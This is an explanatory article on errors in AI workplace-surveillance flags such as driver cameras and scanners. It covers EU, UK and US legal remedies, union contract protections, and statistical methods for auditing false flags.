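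When an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies even if a human made the final decision. The driver whom Uber interviewed might have benefited from it, but it doesn't let a worker appeal a decision or have it corrected.

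Employers were supposed to start complying with the high-risk duties on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone the duties for employment systems to 2 December 2027. It is less clear when workers can use Article 86. A worker could argue that it already applies because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but an employer could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

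The act's ban on employers using AI to infer workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A camera that rated drivers as angry or bored to assess their attitude would therefore be illegal. Drowsiness detection is still allowed because the act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

### The United Kingdom

British employees who lose their jobs over a false flag can claim unfair dismissal if they have worked for the employer for two years. From January 2027, six months will be enough. The tribunal decides whether the employer genuinely believed the employee had broken the rule, had reasonable grounds for that belief after a reasonable investigation, and responded reasonably, not whether the employee actually broke it.

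An employer that dismissed a driver over three camera flags without watching the footage or asking for an explanation would probably lose an unfair dismissal claim. If it watched the clips carefully and listened to the driver, the dismissal could be fair even if the driver was innocent. Even so, this is more protection than most American employees have.

The claim also covers only dismissals. For a written warning, employees mostly depend on the employer's own procedure. Under an official code of practice, employers should investigate and hold a meeting before imposing a penalty, and offer an appeal afterwards. Ignoring the code isn't illegal in itself, but a tribunal that later hears the case can raise the compensation by up to 25%. Self-employed couriers can't claim unfair dismissal, which is one reason Manjang's case against Uber Eats relied on discrimination law.

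The UK kept the GDPR's rights of access and correction after leaving the EU, but it has relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies no longer need one of Article 22's three justifications for most significant automated decisions. They have to tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including the biometric data in a facial recognition check.

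The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so British courts may face the same question as the court in Amsterdam. A British company may now let software suspend a driver first and offer a human review afterwards. For a wrongly flagged driver, much depends on how quickly that review happens, and the act sets no fixed deadline.

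## How can a system's error rate be checked from outside?

An outsider can measure how often flags are wrong by having people judge a random sample of them. This is cheap, but it requires data that the employer or its vendor controls. Nobody seems to have published such an audit for a fleet camera or a warehouse scanner. Unions have mostly restricted what employers can do with flags instead of measuring how many are wrong.

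### Why appeals don't expose a faulty system

Suppose a camera misreads a sign near a depot and wrongly flags 40 drivers in a month, once each. Four of them appeal, each to a different manager, and all four win. Each manager sees one mistake and deletes one flag. The other 36 flags remain, and the camera keeps misreading the sign.

The four drivers can't point out the pattern because each sees only their own flags. The company could find it by counting flags at each junction, but a manager deciding one appeal has little reason to do that. The drivers would have a much stronger case if they knew the camera had flagged 39 colleagues at the same sign.

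### Judging 400 flags

An audit could start with a list of every flag from the past three months, including any that managers later deleted. The auditor picks 400 at random. People with no stake in the result watch each clip and decide whether the driver broke the employer's written rule. The share of flags they judge correct is an estimate of precision.

The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

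Here p is the share of flags judged correct and n is the number of flags in the sample. The margin is widest when p is 50%, where it is 4.9 percentage points for 400 flags. If the judges find 128 of the 400 flags correct, precision is probably between 27% and 37%. Halving the margin would take four times as many flags. The size of the pool hardly matters, so a sample of 400 flags gives about the same margin for a pool of 200,000 as for a pool of 20,000.

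The judges shouldn't know the driver's record or what will happen to the driver. Someone who knows that a clip could cost a driver a bonus may be lenient, and someone who has seen the driver's earlier write-ups may be harsh. The judges also shouldn't know which clips the camera flagged, so the auditor should mix in some unflagged ones. Two people should judge each clip separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

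Some clips will stay unclear. If the judges find 120 flags correct and 240 wrong but can't decide about 40, precision in the sample is between 30% and 40%. The auditor should report that range, because leaving out the unclear clips would make the result look more certain than it is. Asking the driver or visiting the junction might settle a few.

Auditing a warehouse scanner is harder because there may be no video. The auditor would have to sample gaps in scanning as they occur and ask the workers about them the same day.

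### Finding missed infractions

A sample of flags can't show what the camera missed. To find that out, the auditor also has to check occasions that the camera didn't flag, which is difficult when infractions are rare.

The invented stop-sign camera misses five violations among 9,707 unflagged passes. A random sample of 400 of those passes has about an 81% chance of containing no violations. If the sample contains none, the auditor can conclude only that violations make up less than about 0.75% of unflagged passes. The camera could then have missed up to 73 violations, compared with the 95 it caught, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 57% to 100%, and the base rate from about 1% to 1.7%.

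The auditor can work more efficiently by looking where violations are likely. If the speed records show 200 unflagged passes in which the van never slowed below 5 mph, the auditor can check all 200, plus a random sample of the rest. With a decent estimate of the base rate, the auditor can also calculate the false positive rate by dividing the number of wrong flags by that of lawful stops.

### Which workers get the wrong flags?

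A fleet's average precision can be high even when a camera fails badly for a few people. A sample of 400 flags from 20 depots includes only about 20 from each, so the margin of error for a single depot can be as large as 22 percentage points. An auditor who suspects a problem at one depot should therefore sample extra flags from it.

The auditor can also compare groups of workers. With 200 seatbelt flags from women and 200 from men, the auditor can estimate the difference in precision to within about ten percentage points. Precision also falls when a group breaks the rule less often, so even a real difference wouldn't prove that the camera is more likely to flag belted women than belted men. Comparing false flags per 1,000 hours of belted driving would be fairer.

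A sample of flags is unlikely to reveal a bad road sign. If one junction produces 0.5% of a fleet's flags, a sample of 400 will contain about two from that junction, too few to notice. The company should instead count all its flags by junction and compare each count with the number of vans that pass. This requires no video review, and a junction with 30 flags from 12 drivers is worth a visit.

### Who can get the data?

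To check the error rate of the camera in an Amazon delivery van, an auditor would need footage from Amazon or the delivery company. The camera overwrites footage it hasn't uploaded, so an auditor who wants to see unflagged stops has to choose the times in advance and have the company save the footage.

American employers generally have to give a union the information it needs to handle a grievance (a formal complaint under the union contract), which can include records about other workers. A union defending one driver could ask for every flag at the same junction, or for a sample if the full records would be too burdensome to produce. In Gerald Bryson's case, Amazon said handing over every disciplinary notice would be too burdensome, but 400 notices would have been only about 3% of the Staten Island total.

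If the employer refuses to provide information, the union can complain to the National Labor Relations Board, but this can take months. The docket in NLRB's *United States Postal Service* (2023) shows that an Arizona charge alleging both a refusal to provide information and retaliation took eight months to reach a settlement. The footage needed to check a disputed flag could be deleted by then. Also, only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union.

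### What the Teamsters won at UPS

The Teamsters union's contract with UPS, which runs until July 2028, has some of the most detailed rules on tracking and cameras. An earlier version stopped UPS from dismissing a driver based solely on technology but still allowed lesser discipline, according to Teamsters for Democratic Union's *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras*, from a reform group within the union. The text in the Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) goes further:

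- UPS may not discipline an employee based solely on GPS or similar tracking, except for dishonesty.
- Before dismissing someone for any other violation, it must confirm the violation by direct observation or other corroborating evidence.
- Before a written warning based solely on tracking, it must have given the employee verbal counselling for an identical infraction.
- It may not use forward-facing cameras for discipline or record video or audio in the cab.
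- Driver-facing sensors may set off alerts for distraction, and may help identify coaching needs during training or the 30-day probation, but UPS may not use them in discipline.

A tracking error could do the most damage under the exception for dishonesty. If GPS wrongly places a driver two streets from where he says he was, he looks like a liar. The contract reduces this risk by requiring intent to defraud, and it provides that failing to recall what the technology shows isn't dishonest by itself.

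Enforcing the rules on sensors has been harder. UPS told a local union in a letter that the inside sensor only sounds alerts for the driver and that managers can't see the data, according to WSWS's *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers* (2025). WSWS is a socialist news site hostile to the union's leadership. A driver, Wayne Adkins, took several devices apart and found that the sensor is the kind used in ordinary digital cameras. He filed a grievance because the contract bans inward-facing cameras.

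Both descriptions of the hardware could be right, because a device can analyse images without saving them. But Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors* reports that managers in some areas have called drivers in to discuss alerts, which is hard to reconcile with UPS's letter. The union can investigate by demanding evidence that UPS has disabled a camera's functions.

These terms protect drivers even if nobody knows how accurate the sensors are. A false distraction alert is annoying, but it shouldn't lead to a write-up if UPS follows the contract. But neither UPS nor the union has to find out how often the alerts are wrong, and a later contract could let managers use them again.

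### Just cause and arbitration

When a union contract requires just cause for discipline, the employer has to prove its case. If the union and the employer can't settle a grievance, a neutral arbitrator usually decides it.

The Postal Record (2023), the magazine of a US letter carriers' union, describes a problem much like time off task. Some managers were disciplining carriers over "stationary events", periods when a carrier's GPS scanner seems not to move. But the carrier may be filling a large bank of mailboxes, refuelling the van or recovering from the heat, and tall buildings or a failing battery can distort the signal. The union argues that managers must investigate, hear the carrier's side and confirm any time-wasting by watching the carrier at work. This is the union's reading of the contract, but arbitrators do ask whether the employer investigated thoroughly.

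Workers can still lose if the records support the dismissal. In a case summarised in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Arbitration/Discharge (Arb.)* (2026), a transport company dismissed a mechanic who had collected too many points for lateness and absence. The union said the record contained clerical errors, but the arbitrator found that the mechanic had legitimately collected enough points anyway. Individual arbitration should work this way, but it wouldn't reveal whether the same errors affected anyone else.

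Arbitration can fix a problem for all affected workers when the dispute is about a rule. APWU's *Vehicle Maintenance Estimated Repair Times Cannot Be Used for Discipline* (2026) reports a national ruling that the US Postal Service can't use its estimated repair times to discipline mechanics or judge their pace, so no mechanic has to prove that a particular estimate was wrong. NALC's *MRS Summary List* (2025) includes a 1977 settlement that stopped the Postal Service from basing discipline on certain one-day counts.

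Published decisions seem to concern whether an employer may use a kind of evidence, or whether one worker did what the employer alleged. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Caught on candid camera*, for example, a union challenged a bus driver's three-day suspension, arguing that its contract didn't let the company use on-board video to check on employees' conduct. No published award seems to have required an employer to measure its camera's error rate.

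### Pooling workers' data

Workers without a union contract can try to assemble the data themselves. In Europe, they have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, and several groups help them request it together. One of these groups, the British non-profit Worker Info Exchange, processed more than 500 requests to seven companies in eight months, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO Worker Info Exchange publishes new report on data-driven exploitation*. The companies included Uber, Deliveroo and Amazon Flex.

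The drivers' union ADCU says Uber delays individual data requests and then sends incomplete data, so the union organises one large request on behalf of many drivers (ADCU's *Do you work for Uber or UberEats and live in the UK*). Uber argued in a Dutch court that collective requests abused data protection rights, but the court disagreed, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber*.

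The most substantial result so far is about pay. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) combined the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Uber's response to each driver typically contained 40 to 45 files, which few people could make sense of alone. The researchers built software to clean and join the files, and they removed names and replaced driver IDs with codes. They found that Uber kept a larger share of fares in the year after it introduced variable pricing, while most drivers earned less per hour and drivers spent more time waiting for work.

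A single driver's records couldn't have established this. The same method could also reveal clusters of flags if enough workers join. Suppose a bad sign affects ten drivers in a fleet. At least two of them must join the pool for somebody to notice the coincidence. If each driver has a 25% chance of joining, the chance that at least two of the ten do is about 76%. If each has only a 5% chance, it falls to about 9%.

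A pool of volunteers also can't provide a reliable estimate of precision. Drivers with many false flags have more reason to join, and the files may not include the footage needed to judge each flag. Binns and colleagues had an easier task because a trip record already shows what the driver earned.

Workers can collect their own data, but companies can block them. Mateescu's *Challenging Worker Datafication* describes an app called Para that showed DoorDash couriers tip information that was otherwise hidden. In 2021, DoorDash changed its code and cut the app off. Mateescu also points out that collecting data takes continuous work and doesn't by itself give workers the power to change anything.

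### What regulators can do

European data protection authorities can demand a company's records and carry out audits, so they could order a sample like the one described above. They have mostly used these powers to check whether a process is lawful, not how often its results are wrong.

The Dutch fine against Uber shows that these powers are strong but that regulators use them slowly. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes the penalty as the second-largest under the GDPR, but it came six years after the original complaint. To show that nobody had reviewed the deactivations beforehand, the regulator didn't have to work out how many of the drivers had actually committed fraud.

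Public auditors may be better suited to measuring errors. The Queensland Audit Office published the number of photos at each stage of the state's traffic-camera programme, so anyone can see how few of the AI's flags led to fines. But the office audits public bodies, not private delivery fleets.

A law could require audits of private systems, though a vague law might achieve little. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Mateescu reports that civil rights groups criticised the law for major loopholes, for leaving out age and disability, and for giving applicants little useful information. A law on workplace flags would need to specify how the auditor draws the sample of flags and who judges them.

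### Preventing false write-ups

An employer that doesn't know its system's error rate can still make false write-ups less likely. One way is to talk to the worker before writing anything down, as UPS must in some cases. If the first flag leads only to a talk, a write-up requires a second. Suppose a blameless driver averages one false seatbelt flag every five years. The driver has about an 18% chance of at least one in a given year, but less than a 2% chance of two or more. Talking first works well for random errors but badly for recurring ones. If the camera can't see a particular driver's seatbelt, the second flag will come soon, and the manager may take it as proof that the driver ignored the warning.

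Requiring a second source of evidence handles recurring errors better, if that source is independent of the camera. If the second source confirmed 90% of real violations and 10% of false ones, the stop-sign camera's 293 flags would shrink to about 86 correct and 20 wrong, raising precision from 32% to 81%.

Employers can fairly object that direct observation is expensive. If a driver runs 1% of stop signs, a supervisor who secretly follows them through 100 stop signs has only a 63% chance of seeing a violation. Checking speed records or a map of the junction would be cheaper, and the employer could reserve direct observation for cases that might end in dismissal.

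A stronger objection is that strict rules on evidence could keep dangerous people at work. Canadian HR Reporter's *Was dismissal appropriate?* describes a bus driver near Vancouver who chased and kicked a passenger after a fare dispute. Video captured the assault, and in February 2026 an arbitrator upheld his dismissal. A contract banning all use of video in discipline would have made such a case harder to prove. A narrower rule could let employers use footage after a crash or a complaint but bar them from disciplining anyone based only on a software flag. In-cab alerts could continue under either rule, so a driver falling asleep would still get a warning.

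Nobody knows how many crashes the threat of discipline prevents beyond those the alerts prevent. In June 2026, ATRI, a trucking research institute, was still recruiting companies for a study of how driver-facing cameras affect safety (Guthrie, 2026, *ATRI invites motor carriers to participate in driver-facing cameras study*).

Old flags could also expire. Suppose three flags lead to a write-up, and a blameless driver averages one false flag every ten weeks. Without expiry, this driver will get a write-up after about 30 weeks. If flags expire after four weeks, the chance of having at least three at the end of any four-week period is about 0.8%, compared with 76% for someone who averages one flag a week. A driver who really breaks a rule every ten weeks would usually avoid a write-up too. That may be acceptable for rolling through stop signs but not for falling asleep, so serious infractions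 should count for longer. Whatever the period, an employer shouldn't keep counting a flag after deleting the footage that could disprove it.

Finally, employers or vendors could publish their error rates. To measure them, two people could each review 400 flagged and 400 unflagged clips. At two minutes per clip, this would take about 53 hours of work in total and cost around $1,600 at $30 an hour. That is a lot for a delivery company with 30 vans, but not for Amazon or a camera vendor. Trade secrets are a weak objection, because the reviewers need the clips and the employer's rules, not the software's code.

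Privacy is a better objection, since the clips show drivers and passers-by. WSWS reports that Lytx, which makes the UPS devices, paid $4.25 million to settle a lawsuit by Illinois truckers over facial data, though Lytx denied breaking the law. An auditor could reduce the risk by watching the clips on the company's premises and recording only the verdicts. But employers don't always raise privacy concerns in good faith. Mateescu describes Amazon posters that warned warehouse workers to protect their privacy from a union collecting signatures.

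Employers also have a reason not to want the error rate known. If a company publishes a precision of 32%, any worker who has been written up can cite it. If it publishes how many violations the camera misses, a crash victim can cite that figure too. Few employers are likely to publish these figures unless a contract, a customer or a law requires it.

Any such requirement should cover missed violations as well as precision. Otherwise a vendor could improve its published figure by raising the threshold, and outsiders would not see how many more violations the camera missed.
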